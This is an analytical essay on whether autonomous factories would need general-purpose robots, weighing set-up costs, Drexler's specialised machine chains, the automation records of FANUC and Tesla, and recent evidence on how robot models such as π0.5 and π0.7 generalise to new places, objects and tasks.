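If a chip factory replaced half its staff with robot arms bolted to the floor, Cotra would count it as progress because the factory would need fewer people. Lee already expects partial automation of this kind, so it would not change his forecast much. If robotics advanced rapidly with very few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. But if humanoids could take over a growing share of jobs, he could imagine machines doing all the work after a decade or so. Cotra allows that he may be right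 about the last stage of automation, which might need humanoids or something more exotic even if specialised machines did most of the work before then.

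## How much full automation depends on general-purpose robots

Specialised machines that each do one task or a few similar ones could do much of the work in an autonomous factory. How much the factory would also need general-purpose robots depends on the number of different tasks and the cost of preparing a machine for each additional one.

### The cost of one more task

Before an ordinary industrial robot is useful, engineers have to install it, program it and fit it into the production line. The consultancy BCG put the average cost of this work at $46,000 for a spot-welding robot in the American car industry in 2014, down from $81,000 in 2005. The total cost was $133,000, and the robot's own hardware and software made up about a quarter of that. These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of automating an unfamiliar task today, because they are old and engineers know welding better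 than most jobs.

If robots cannot generalise, each task has its own set-up cost F, so preparing machines for N tasks costs N × F. If they generalise well, the cost is T + N × s, where T is the cost of training a shared model and s is a small cost for each task. General-purpose robots are cheaper to prepare once N exceeds T ÷ (F − s).

Running costs also matter, because a specialised machine usually does its one job more cheaply than a general-purpose robot. Suppose the machine costs $46,000 to set up and $5 an hour to run, while the robot costs $1,000 to prepare for a task and $20 an hour to run. A person costs $25 an hour, BCG's figure for a human welder. The $5, $1,000 and $20 figures are invented.

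| Task over five years | Specialised machine | General-purpose robot, without shared training | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common weld, 30,000 hours | $196,000 | $601,000 | $750,000 |
| Rare repair, 100 hours | $46,500 | $3,000 | $2,500 |

The specialised machine is cheaper for any task that takes more than 3,000 hours, but far more expensive for the rare repair. An industry with 1,000 tasks like the weld and 100,000 like the repair would spend about $4.8 billion on specialised machines for everything. The rare tasks would account for a quarter of the working hours but 96% of the cost. If training a shared model cost $2 billion, the industry could use specialised machines for the welds and general-purpose robots for the repairs, for about $2.5 billion in total. With only 10,000 rare tasks, specialised machines for everything would be cheaper, and training the model would start to save money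 at about 46,000.

A company that can hire people has a cheaper option for the rare tasks, which is to have people do them. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds something similar for computer vision, estimating that a single firm would find it worthwhile to automate only about 11% of the work, measured by pay, that the technology could affect. Most of the savings would come from automating part of a task and leaving the rest to people. Sharing one system among all the firms that do the same task spreads the development cost and makes more automation worthwhile. An autonomous factory would have no workers to do the rare tasks, so its owner would have to pay for one of the two machine options.

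Setting up one task at a time is also slow. Suppose each of the 100,000 rare tasks takes an engineer six months, and the industry has 5,000 engineers. They could automate 10,000 tasks a year and finish in ten years if nothing changed. But products and equipment change, and if a tenth of the finished set-ups needed redoing every year, the engineers would have only about 65,000 tasks working after ten years and would spend more and more of their time on old ones.

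Robots don't need to generalise very far to avoid some of this work. *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest batch of a product worth making:

Minimum batch = (fixed cost + cost of switching) ÷ (price − cost of making one more)

If the fixed cost is $10,000, switching the line to a new product costs $40,000, and each part brings in $50 more than it costs to make, a batch needs at least 1,000 parts to break even. If adaptable robots eliminate the switching cost, the minimum falls to 200. BCG describes a Czech electrical socket factory where one worker oversaw a line of robots with cameras. The robots needed only ten minutes to adjust to a different product, and did so up to 30 times a week. They could handle new sockets, but they probably couldn't repair the conveyor.

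### Drexler's chains of simple machines

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, points out in AI Prospects' *Toward deep automation* that simple machines already perform most of the motions in a factory. He thinks people who imagine factories full of humanoids have misunderstood mass production. Humanoids would replace people in the remaining jobs, and he considers them needlessly expensive, clumsy and slow. One robot hand he mentions cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and support.

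He asks the reader to consider a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. A general-purpose robot has to perform them one after another. A chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making a single motion, works on 1,000 products at once, so a finished product comes off the end every time the devices move. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and takes a second per motion, while a simple device costs a hundredth as much and works ten times as fast:

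- Ten robots cost $1 million and make 36 products an hour.
- A chain of 1,000 devices also costs $1 million, and makes 36,000 products an hour.

Drexler's illustrative ratios imply that the chain makes 1,000 times as much for the same money. Shaun Edwards, who co-founded a company that automates parcel handling, gives a smaller gap for one real job. In *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* (2026), he says the best humanoid demonstrations reach about 1,000 picks an hour in parcel sorting, compared with 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised sorters. He adds that one leading developer's humanoids cost several hundred thousand dollars each. His company competes with humanoids, but he expects them to become affordable if manufacturers can build enough of them.

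The thousandfold advantage also depends on having a use for 36,000 products an hour. According to IFR, the robotics industry's international federation, FANUC was making around 8,000 robots a month when it built its 750,000th robot. If each robot needed one of Drexler's products, the chain would finish a month's supply in about 13 minutes and then stand idle. Four general-purpose robots could meet the same demand for $400,000. Screws, bearings and phone parts sell in large enough numbers to keep a fast chain busy, but many factory machines do not sell in such numbers.

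Drexler proposes using AI to reduce the cost of designing so many special machines. AI would design each machine so that existing machine tools and 3D printers could make its parts, and would design the product and the factory to suit the machine. Engineers could also adapt outdoor work to simple machines, for example by making solar panels that a machine can lay in rows. As early evidence, he cites a Chinese company that makes chess-playing robots, whose boss told the BBC that using AI in engineering had cut the cost from around $40,000 to $1,000. The saving is large, but this is the company's own claim and concerns a toy.

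If AI cut the $46,000 of engineering in the example above by 90%, a specialised machine for the rare repair would cost $5,100 instead of $46,500, and the $2 billion of shared training would no longer be worth it. However, this comparison leaves out the cost of idle machines. A machine for a job that takes 20 hours a year is idle more than 99% of the time. At about $33,000 each, roughly what BCG's figures imply for a welding robot without its fixtures and safety equipment, 100,000 of them would cost $3.3 billion. About 400 general-purpose robots could do all the rare repairs if each worked 5,000 hours a year and spent no time travelling. Using the same body for many jobs is therefore worth a lot, even if preparing a machine for each job costs almost nothing.

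Redesigning equipment could reduce the number of rare jobs. If every motor in a factory came in the same cartridge, one simple machine could swap them all. This would be much easier in a new factory than in an existing mine or power grid, where the equipment may have decades of use left.

Drexler accepts that assembling unique parts into new machines needs something like human adaptability. He calls automating this work very difficult, and relatively unimportant because it comes up so rarely, and AI Prospects allows for human labour where necessary. That makes sense if the goal is cheap goods, but for autonomous manufacturing, a task that comes up once a year still matters if the factory stops until somebody does it. Drexler makes a strong case that general-purpose robots will do a small share of the motions in an advanced factory, but he does not show that the factory could run without them.

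### What people still do at FANUC

FANUC is well suited to specialised automation because its factories make large numbers of similar products, and its own engineers design both the products and the robots that make them. If a task is done once on every robot and FANUC makes 96,000 robots a year, a set-up cost of $46,000 comes to less than 50 cents per robot over the first year's production.

According to FANUC's *Full Automation Using ROBOTS*, the company's controller cabinet factory, which opened in 2000, was its first attempt to fully automate cabinet production, and robots in the original building cut, bend, weld and paint the metal. Shinichi Tanzawa, the head of FANUC Europe, said in Controls, Drives & Automation's *Leading by example* (2021) that the company was using more than 4,000 robots in its own plants, and that only a handful of people worked in some of them.

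AMT's *Lights-Out Manufacturing* (2021), from an American trade association, goes further and says that production can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. It also repeats the estimate of 50 robots a day, or about 1,500 a month. That is less than a fifth of the output IFR reported, so the estimate is either out of date or covers only part of the company's production. FANUC's own descriptions of unattended running mention nights and weekends rather than a month.

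Tanzawa said that most people in the factories were engineers working behind the scenes, who got an alarm on their phones when something went wrong. Industrial Automation India also lists preventive maintenance, programming and supervision as human jobs. GE described a visit to FANUC's headquarters where guests stopped to stare at a single worker among long rows of machines, who seemed to be cleaning or lubricating them. People still do some of the inspection and assembly.

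These jobs have little in common except that each is hard to reduce to a fixed routine. Engineers keep finding ways to automate some of them. DirectIndustry (2026) reports that FANUC has demonstrated robots assembling cable harnesses, the bundles of wires inside cars and other machines. This has long been difficult because cables bend unpredictably. But after more than two decades, even FANUC, with its volumes, expertise and cheap access to robots, still has people on call. Its record supports Drexler's view of how far specialised machines can go in production and Lee's view of who looks after them.

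### Tesla's retreat from automation

Tesla tried to automate much faster with its Model 3. In its first-quarter 2018 shareholder letter, Tesla (2018) admitted it had made a mistake "by adding too much automation too quickly". It went back to manual or partly automated work on parts of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials around the factory, and two steps of final assembly.

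The best-known failure was a machine that Elon Musk, the chief executive, called "fluffer bot". In Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), he said that it used cameras to place fibreglass mats on battery packs. It often failed to pick up a mat or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept breaking down. Maintenance engineers had to be available day and night, and Musk said that employing them cost far more than paying people to place the mats by hand.

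Tesla was making about 3,000 packs a week. If a person needed half a minute for each pack, placing the mats would take 25 hours a week, while keeping just one engineer on duty around the clock takes 168 hours. So a machine that replaces one simple task can create a larger amount of skilled work, which is also harder to automate.

Musk eventually asked whether the car needed the mats at all. Tesla tested a car with and without them and found no difference in cabin noise. This illustrates Drexler's point about redesigning products, since removing a part is cheaper than building a robot to fit it. Tesla had already simplified the car in other ways. It wrote in its letter that final assembly had fewer than 50 steps, about 70% fewer than a conventional line, and that every Model 3 used the same body frame.

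Most of Tesla's automation worked. Robots welded almost the whole body and fitted the seats, wheels and instrument panel. So the episode does not show that car factories need humanoids, or that specialised automation had reached its limit in 2018. Tesla called the return to manual work temporary, and its finance chief expected much of the extra labour to go once production was stable. Musk, by contrast, expected costs to fall when the company removed poorly suited robot stations.

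IBM had come to a similar conclusion about assembling products such as printers. One of its managers, Steve Ward, said in *Working Without Workers* that getting "the last person out cost a ton of money", and that the company had found better uses for the money. According to the trade magazine *Assembly*, a factory without people is often technically possible but hard to justify financially, especially in assembly. This doesn't prove that the last jobs are impossible to automate, because companies that can hire someone cheaply have had little reason to find out.

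### When people do one task in twenty

Binder does not think the last few tasks would delay growth for long. He argues that if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because people freed from the other 19 can move to the remaining one.

Suppose 1,000 sites each have 20 workers and 20 tasks, and every task takes the same amount of labour. If machines take over 19 of the tasks, each site needs only one person's labour, so the original 20,000 workers could run 20,000 sites. More generally, if people must still supply a fraction f of the labour, output can grow by a factor of 1/f. This fraction depends on working hours rather than the number of tasks, so if the one remaining task took a fifth of the original hours, output could grow only fivefold.

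Lee's examples show why one person's labour may not be enough to run a site. In Cotra and Lee, he mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. The people who do these jobs cannot all live in one place, and his Chilean mine would need someone nearby even on a day with only an hour's work. Staying with 1,000 original sites of 20 workers each, here is how far output could grow by adding identical sites:

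| Assumption | People tied up at each site | Possible growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| Every freed worker can move and retrain, and one person per site is enough | 1 | 20 times |
| Only half of the freed workers can move and retrain | 1 | 10.5 times |
| Someone must be there on all four shifts | 4 | 5 times |
| Two different specialists must be there on all four shifts | 8 | 2.5 times |

Binder's view depends on the assumptions in the top row, or something close to them. Former office workers would have to be willing to go to the new mines and factories and able to do the work there. AI could help by directing their work, but it could not make them fit enough to climb poles all day. Remote supervision would also save some labour. Edwards thinks one person could oversee 50 or more robots and step in when they meet something unusual. However, a supervisor in another city cannot free a jammed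 rock crusher without a capable machine beside it.

Lee's objection holds only if the leftover work is too scattered for a travelling crew to cover or too urgent to wait for one. Some of the work is neither. For example, one team can look after thousands of telephone poles because most faults can wait a day. The objection is also weaker when companies expand existing sites instead of opening new ones. Four people who are busy only a quarter of the time could serve a mine four times as large, which would raise the possible growth from five times back to 20 times. Large sites lose little even without expanding. If people still do one task in 20 at a factory that once employed 2,000, there is full-time work for 100 of them, enough to cover every shift and several specialities.

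So geography probably lowers Binder's figure, perhaps by a lot for small and remote sites, without making rapid growth impossible. But Lee raised these jobs when Cotra asked whether a few thousand people might be enough to keep an AI civilisation going, and the jobs' geographic spread matters much more for that question. An economy could grow twentyfold with people doing one task in 20, but it would still employ as many people in production as it did at the start, and it could stop if they all left.

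Binder expects that somebody will know how to automate the final tasks by the time output has grown twentyfold. At his eventual rate of one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, although he expects the first doublings to be slower. Every earlier attempt to automate the remaining tasks would have failed, but the reward for automating them would be much larger because a shortage of workers would raise wages.

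In the first example, a person did the rare repair for $2,500, at $25 an hour. A general-purpose robot did it for $3,000 excluding training, or $23,000 when the $2 billion training cost was divided equally among the 100,000 rare tasks. With training included, employers would start to prefer the robot when wages passed $230 an hour, provided that robots could learn the work.

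## How well robots now handle new objects, places and tasks

Robots could take over rare repairs only if they can do work that nobody prepared them for, and few published tests measure that directly. Epoch AI's early 2026 review covers 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, and tries to judge what robots can do beyond polished demonstrations. For each task, the reviewers assessed the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and excluded robots that followed a script or were controlled by a person.

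### Ratings for industrial work

The review places every task on one of five levels:

- Early research stage: robots have done only fragments of the task.
- Significant limits in lab: robots have shown some of the skills, but under severe constraints.
- Validated in lab: robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled conditions.
- Pilot deployment: robots do the task in the real world, but only in a few places or for a narrow range of work.
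- Production deployment: robots do the task commercially, safely and well enough to be worth the money.

The five industrial tasks cover almost the whole scale.

| Task | Rating | Best evidence | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place items of varying weight and fragility | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan arm and Boston Dynamics' Stretch work in warehouses | Vulcan can hardly move around, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right spot |
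| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | A humanoid from the company Figure was over 95% reliable in a one-hour uncut video | No test on other package types |
| Insert small objects such as keys | Significant limits in lab | Robots have turned keys, laced shoes and put earphones in their case | No test on new locks, shoes or cases |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots have plugged cables into ports that are easy to reach | No robot had tried the whole job |
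| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot has held planks in position | A person drove all the screws |

To complete the PC task, a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside an ordinary case, and the computer must then start. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged power, USB and network cables into the front of a computer, where there is plenty of room. Another robot had inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. CATL, a Chinese battery maker, claims that humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. This is the most impressive of the three results because the cables are flexible, but the figure is the company's own and covers only one production job. FANUC has since demonstrated cable-harness assembly, which is more evidence that robots are getting better with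 cables. However, assembling a harness doesn't require reaching into a cramped case, so the rating probably still holds.

Berkeley's furniture robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. Physical Intelligence's April 2026 tests of π0.7 cover laundry, cardboard boxes, kitchen appliances and household cleaning, so they give little reason to rate furniture assembly higher on the scale.

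Epoch AI found that developers rarely demonstrate generalisation, and concluded that nobody should assume it without an explicit test. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that the developers had trained it on those particular locks. Success averaged about 52% across the company's "Robot Olympics", a set of difficult tasks. Google DeepMind's shoe-lacing robot succeeded 70% of the time after 2,000 demonstrations, but only 40% of the time on a messier version of the task, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

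Some people would dispute the high rating for warehouse picking. Ajay Kulkarni, who runs the software company Tiger Data, writes in Automation World's *The Three Bottlenecks Preventing C-3PO's Arrival* that robots still cannot pick a warehouse's entire product range well enough to replace a human picker. He gives no figures, but his claim is compatible with the high rating, because Vulcan calls for a person for items it cannot handle. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems were more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. At 1,000 picks an hour, that would still leave one to ten failures an hour for people to sort out.

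Robots are also typically 3–10 times slower than people, though Vulcan is close to human speed. Epoch AI argues that speed is not the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day, but the longer hours make up for only part of the gap. A robot that is four times slower than a person, as Figure's package sorter was, does five hours' worth of human work in 20 hours. To match a person's eight-hour shift in that time, a robot could be at most 2.5 times slower. An owner could buy more robots, but slow robots put more hours of wear on their joints per job.

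### New places

The best-known test in unfamiliar places comes from *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a predecessor of π0.7. The researchers took two-armed wheeled robots into three real homes that were absent from the training data and had them put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and various items in a drawer. Most jobs took two to five minutes, and the researchers ran ten trials of each. They scored roughly the share of steps completed, so a robot that put half the dishes in the sink would get about 50%. They reported that the robots succeeded consistently in all three homes.

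A second experiment better shows how much the unfamiliar setting mattered. The researchers trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. Each version used the same amount of data, so only the variety of locations changed. Performance generally improved with more locations. The 104-location version did about as well as one trained on data from the test rooms, so unfamiliar rooms reduced its performance very little.

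However, a robot that does equally well in familiar and unfamiliar rooms can still fail often in both. Epoch AI notes that π0.5 often did not succeed on its first try. Black and colleagues report that it struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. Its own arm sometimes hid the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly while putting things away. A maintenance robot would face similar trouble with an unfamiliar latch on an access panel, or a bolt hidden behind its own gripper.

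Ten trials are also too few to show high reliability. A robot that succeeds 74% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, and one that succeeds 94% of the time has about the same chance of succeeding 50 times in a row. Showing with about 95% confidence that a robot is at least 99.9% reliable would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

π0.7 has had a more varied test. Ai and colleagues gave it 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. In each scenario, the robot had to follow three to six instructions in a row, such as tidying objects, using furniture and cleaning up spills. They report a high success rate, well above those of π0.5 and the intermediate model, π0.6.

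DYNA Robotics, which sells laundry-folding robots, has also shown its system folding clothes in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, according to Epoch AI. Companies ran all of these tests on their own products.

Homes probably vary more than factories do, so these results are encouraging for industry. But household objects are mostly light, and household tasks allow a lot of error. Putting a plate in a sink, for example, takes much less precision than fitting a bearing straight onto its shaft.

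### New objects

Black and colleagues also tested whether π0.5 could pick named objects off a kitchen counter and put them in a drawer or sink. Some objects were new examples of familiar categories, and others belonged to categories missing from the robot training data. The researchers separately measured how often the robot chose the right object and how often it put the object in the right place. Both rates improved as the training locations became more varied, but they improved faster for familiar categories.

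Training the model without captions, questions and other material from the web made it significantly worse at handling unfamiliar categories of object. Part of the difficulty is therefore identifying which object an instruction refers to. A robot in a repair shop might be able to lift a shaft seal, but it first has to recognise it.

π0.7 can cope with less direct instructions. When Ai and colleagues told robots to pick up the object they would use to eat soup, or the fruit on the largest plate, π0.7 did much better than its predecessors. All of the models managed plain requests such as "pick up the spoon". The gain here was in understanding the request, since picking up a spoon takes the same movement however somebody describes it.

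Folding is a harder test of movement because cloth changes shape as the robot handles it. According to Epoch AI, π0.6 folded 50 new items of clothing in a new home. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. DYNA's robots have folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients, and 99% of the results were acceptable, but towels vary much less than household laundry.

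The condition of an object may matter as much as its type. Epoch AI noted that nobody had tested kitchen robots on dried rather than fresh food residue, or on a nearly full dishwasher rather than a nearly empty one. Factories have many similar cases. A rusted bolt is easy to recognise as a bolt, but a robot has to use more force to loosen it without breaking it, and may need a different tool.

### New tasks

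The most careful comparison of how robots learn new tasks is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025). The team pretrained a large behavior model (the institute's name for a robot foundation model) on about 1,700 hours of robot data, including more than 500 tasks recorded in-house. They then fine-tuned it on one task at a time and compared it with a model trained from scratch on that task alone.

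The team ran 50 real trials for each task, model and condition, and usually 200 in simulation. The people running the real trials did not know which model was controlling the robot, and the order was random. They matched the objects' positions to an image laid over the camera view, so each model started from nearly the same scene. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the real trials and disagreed with the original judgement of success in only 2.3% of those.

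Five of the real-world tasks were long jobs absent from the pretraining data, including slicing an apple, setting a breakfast table and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. The pretrained model had a clearly higher success rate than the model trained from scratch on two of the five, and completed clearly more of the steps on four. Only the pretrained model ever finished the breakfast task, and it outperformed the other model there even when the team fine-tuned it on just 15% of the demonstrations. In simulation, pretraining cut the demonstrations needed for a given performance by more than 70%.

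The bicycle rotor task is the closest of these to machine repair. The pretrained model got part of the way through the job in every trial, while the other model sometimes made no progress. But the team chose difficult tasks, aiming for success rates around 50%, so the results are more useful for comparing the training methods than for judging how well robots could do such jobs after further preparation.

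Both models in this comparison learned from demonstrations of every new task. The Toyota team also ran pretrained models on five new simulated tasks without fine-tuning, but reported only how much of each task the models completed, because full successes were rare even after fine-tuning. On familiar real tasks, the pretrained model without fine-tuning was no better than a model trained from scratch, and was clearly worse in three of eight comparisons, though a data-processing error may have reduced its performance. If the savings in demonstrations carried over to factory work, a repair that needed 100 demonstrations might need 15 to 30. Preparing a general-purpose robot for each task would then cost much less, but a person would still have to give the demonstrations.

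π0.7 has gone a little further. When Ai and colleagues told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, with no further guidance, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. Step-by-step coaching helped a great deal, and after training on those sessions the robot did about as well on its own.

To check how new the task was, the researchers searched the training data for air fryers. They found two recordings of a robot closing one, and some from a public dataset made with a different type of arm. The robot had probably combined movements it already knew, such as pulling a handle, gripping an object and putting it in a container. Many factory jobs consist of similarly familiar movements, though easing a tight bearing off a shaft may not.

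The same model can also transfer a skill to a different robot. Ai and colleagues had recorded most of their laundry folding on small, light arms, and none on a pair of heavier industrial arms. π0.7 still folded shirts with the heavier pair. It gripped the cloth from directly above, whereas the operators of the small arms had often used a tilted grip. Ten experienced teleoperators who were also folding shirts on the heavier arms for the first time scored 90.9% on average, and π0.7 did about as well. If this works for industrial skills, a factory would not need new demonstrations whenever it bought a different arm.

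Two other results for π0.7 are impressive but concern tasks included in its training data. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence published π*0.6, which used reinforcement learning to improve success rates and speed. π0.7 matched the specialised π*0.6 models at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry without separate fine-tuning for each job. It also did about as well as fine-tuned models on several tasks that require memory. One model can therefore perform many trained skills well, which is useful in a factory.

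### Memorised positions and camera views

A robot can score well on a test without having learned to find the object. Suppose the elbow housing is in the same spot in every demonstration. Imitation training rewards the model for reproducing the recorded movements, so it may learn to reach for that spot whatever the camera shows. If the housing is in that spot in 90 of 100 test trials, a robot that has learned this will score 90% without ever looking for the housing. Moving the housing to a new spot in every trial would expose the problem.

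A fixed camera can have a similar effect. The model may learn to associate a housing in the middle of the image with particular joint angles. If somebody moves the camera, the housing appears elsewhere in the image, and the arm goes to the wrong place.

Ai and colleagues tested whether models just repeat what they did in training. Their recordings showed robots putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub, so the researchers told the robot to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. They also told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when the recordings only showed the reverse. Earlier models struggled, and the researchers say models trained on such data often ignore the instruction and copy the familiar behaviour. π0.7 did much better, though on the fridge task it needed a generated picture of what the scene should look like next.

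Toyota compared the fine-tuned model with the one trained from scratch, using 16 familiar simulated tasks. The fine-tuned model was clearly better on only three tasks under normal conditions, and on ten when the team changed the conditions. Both models usually did worse after the change, but pretraining had made the fine-tuned model more robust, an advantage that was largely hidden under normal conditions.

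Even so, the effect of a change can be hard to predict. On one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned model succeeded in only about a third of the 200 normal trials. In 89 of them, the robot never moved from its starting position, which did not happen when the team altered the conditions. A robot can therefore fail at a task it has practised, and a change in the surroundings can happen to prevent the failure.

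Researchers are building tests that make such changes systematically. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) recreates real scenes in simulation and varies the textures and the positions of objects. Unlike a single overall score, tests like this can show which change causes a failure, which helps a factory owner work out whether the robot needs a fixed camera, a tidy bench or more practice with the part.

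### Tests by outside researchers

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to test general-purpose models outside their developers' laboratories. Evaluators at seven universities compared seven publicly available models on the same type of robot arm, choosing the tasks and surroundings themselves. In each comparison, they ran two models one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. They then recorded which model they preferred and how much of the task each had completed.

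The study used 612 such comparisons. To check the resulting ranking, the evaluators also tried the other five models on each task, for 4,284 trials in all. Rankings from the paired comparisons agreed with the full results much better than rankings from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 trials per model. A fixed set of 17 tasks may suit one model, and it covers only a small part of what a general-purpose robot should be able to do.

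A standard way to turn paired comparisons into a ranking is to give each model a strength score, a or b, and estimate:

Probability that model A beats model B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

A should win 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and 88% if its score is two points higher. This calculation doesn't account for some tasks being so easy or so hard that both models do equally well. Atreya and colleagues therefore added estimates of how difficult the tasks were and how well each model suited them, which made the ranking more accurate.

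RoboArena had some ties to the companies. Three of its researchers, Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, also worked on π0.5, and the strongest model in the comparison built on Physical Intelligence's earlier π0. These ties probably had little effect on the results, because the evaluators did not know which model they were running. A bigger limitation is that the ranking only compares the models with each other and does not measure whether any of them is good enough for a factory.

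Pertsch (2026) has since said, in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, that the maintainers found some evidence that the benchmark had been manipulated and took steps to protect the results. The robotics researcher Chris Paxton explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* that some teams volunteered to evaluate models but often did not complete all the comparisons assigned to them. Incomplete testing could easily distort a ranking. If a model won 20 of 40 comparisons but ten of its defeats went unreported, its success rate would appear to be 67% instead of 50%. RoboArena now marks models that have had few tests.

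NVIDIA, which makes chips and develops robot models, runs a simulated benchmark called RoboLab with 120 tasks. Some of the success rates NVIDIA publishes appear below. "Complex" tasks have more steps or need more reasoning.

| Model | All tasks | Simple tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 59.4% | 50.6% |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
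| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 40.6% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.0% |

The best score has risen fast. When Paxton wrote his comparison, NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had just taken first place from π0.5, and he was struck by how well older models still performed. Ten entries now score higher than Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. NVIDIA classes the two leaders as agentic language models, which presumably means a language model plans the work and calls other software to carry it out. π0.5 outputs the movements itself. AMP1 also appears to use depth measurements, which π0.5 does not.

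AMP1's 86% does not show how often it would succeed on a real bench. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab ranks models in much the same order as RoboArena, but two tests can agree on the order and still give very different success rates. The Toyota team found two tasks on which robots did better in reality than in simulation, though in one case the simulation may have stopped before the robot could finish. NVIDIA has paused new submissions while it revises the process.

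RoboArena and RoboLab mostly involve picking things up and putting them somewhere else, so their results give little evidence of how well robots handle screws, cables or stuck parts. Paxton thinks researchers are still fairly bad even at the general version of this task, finding any object in a home and moving it anywhere. About 60 teams entered a competition on this that he helped run at Meta. The winner, both in simulation and in a real apartment, used an engineered method with learned vision rather than a model that had learned the whole task.

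### Errors over twenty steps

Replacing a bearing might take 20 steps, and a robot that does each step fairly reliably can still fail to finish the job most of the time. If each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent, and the robot cannot correct mistakes, the chance of finishing n steps is p^n. With 95% success per step, the robot completes 0.95^20, or 36%, of its jobs. With 99%, it completes 82%. To complete 99% of them, it would need about 99.95% success per step, or one error in 2,000 steps.

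Recovering from errors changes this a lot. If the robot can notice and undo a share r of its errors, then retry the step once with the same chance of success p, each step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × r × p.

| Share of errors the robot can undo | 20-step jobs completed at 95% per step | 20-step jobs completed at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 59% | 90% |
| 90% | 86% | 98% |
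| All | 95% | 99.8% |

A robot that succeeds at 95% of steps and can undo 90% of its errors finishes more jobs than one that succeeds at 99% of steps but cannot undo any errors. Teaching a robot to recover may be easier than making every movement almost perfect. Recovery also adds little time, since the first robot needs only about one extra attempt per job.

Some robots can already recover from minor errors. Epoch AI describes a robot straightening misaligned earphones as it put them in their case. The robot was from Skild AI, which trains one model for many types of robot. Figure's package sorter sometimes struggled but carried on without long interruptions. DYNA's robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help. About five napkins were folded badly, but none of them stopped the run. A badly folded napkin does not affect the next one, whereas a bearing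 pressed on crookedly can ruin the shaft, which a second attempt will not fix.

The robot must also detect when something has gone wrong. The Toyota robot that never moved from its starting position made no attempt that it could correct. A robot running π0.5 made a different kind of error when it kept opening and closing a drawer after the step was complete. On a factory floor, a force sensor or a second camera could confirm that a part is in place before the robot continues.

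The table is based on the assumption that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is reasonable if the gripper slipped by chance but not if the robot cannot open an unfamiliar latch. The pattern of failures also matters more than the average success rate per step. In a 20-step job, a robot that always completes 19 steps and always fails at the twentieth has an average of 95% but never finishes. A robot that fails at every step in 5% of jobs and completes the others has the same average but finishes 95% of jobs. New objects and tasks tend to produce the first pattern, because one unfamiliar part can make the robot fail every time.

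### Reliability and variety together

Robots can now do simple household work in places absent from their training, and the π0.5 model performed about as well in unfamiliar rooms as in familiar ones. The evidence on new objects is strongest for grasping, with warehouse robots handling thousands of types of object with more than 99% reliability. It is much weaker for objects that are stuck, damaged or hard to open. Robots are less capable still at completely new tasks. Pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations they need to learn a task, and a robot can sometimes do most of a new one by combining familiar movements, but it usually needs coaching to finish.

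The robots with success rates around 99% fold towels, plug in battery connectors or pick items in a warehouse designed around them. The robots that handle the most variety mostly do light household tasks, and their developers have tested them in tens of trials rather than thousands. No robot has yet shown both high reliability and the ability to handle variety on a job like the elbow repair, where it would have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, loosen worn parts and fit new ones precisely without human help.

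## Whether more data and better AI would be enough

More recordings should help if robots handle variety badly because their training covers too little of it, and progress in AI should help if their software isn't clever enough. But if robots cannot feel what they are doing, they may need better hands before they can do delicate work. Letting a skilled person control the robot and seeing whether it still fails is one way to find out which of these problems limits a particular job.

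### More places and more objects

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) gives the most careful measurements of how much extra variety in training data helps. The researchers mainly studied two jobs, pouring water into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its mat, and recorded people doing them with hand-held grippers. In the main experiment, they trained models on recordings from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 places, each with its own bottle or mouse. They then tested every model in eight new places, with two new objects in each.

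The results roughly followed a power law:

Shortfall from a perfect score = β × X^α

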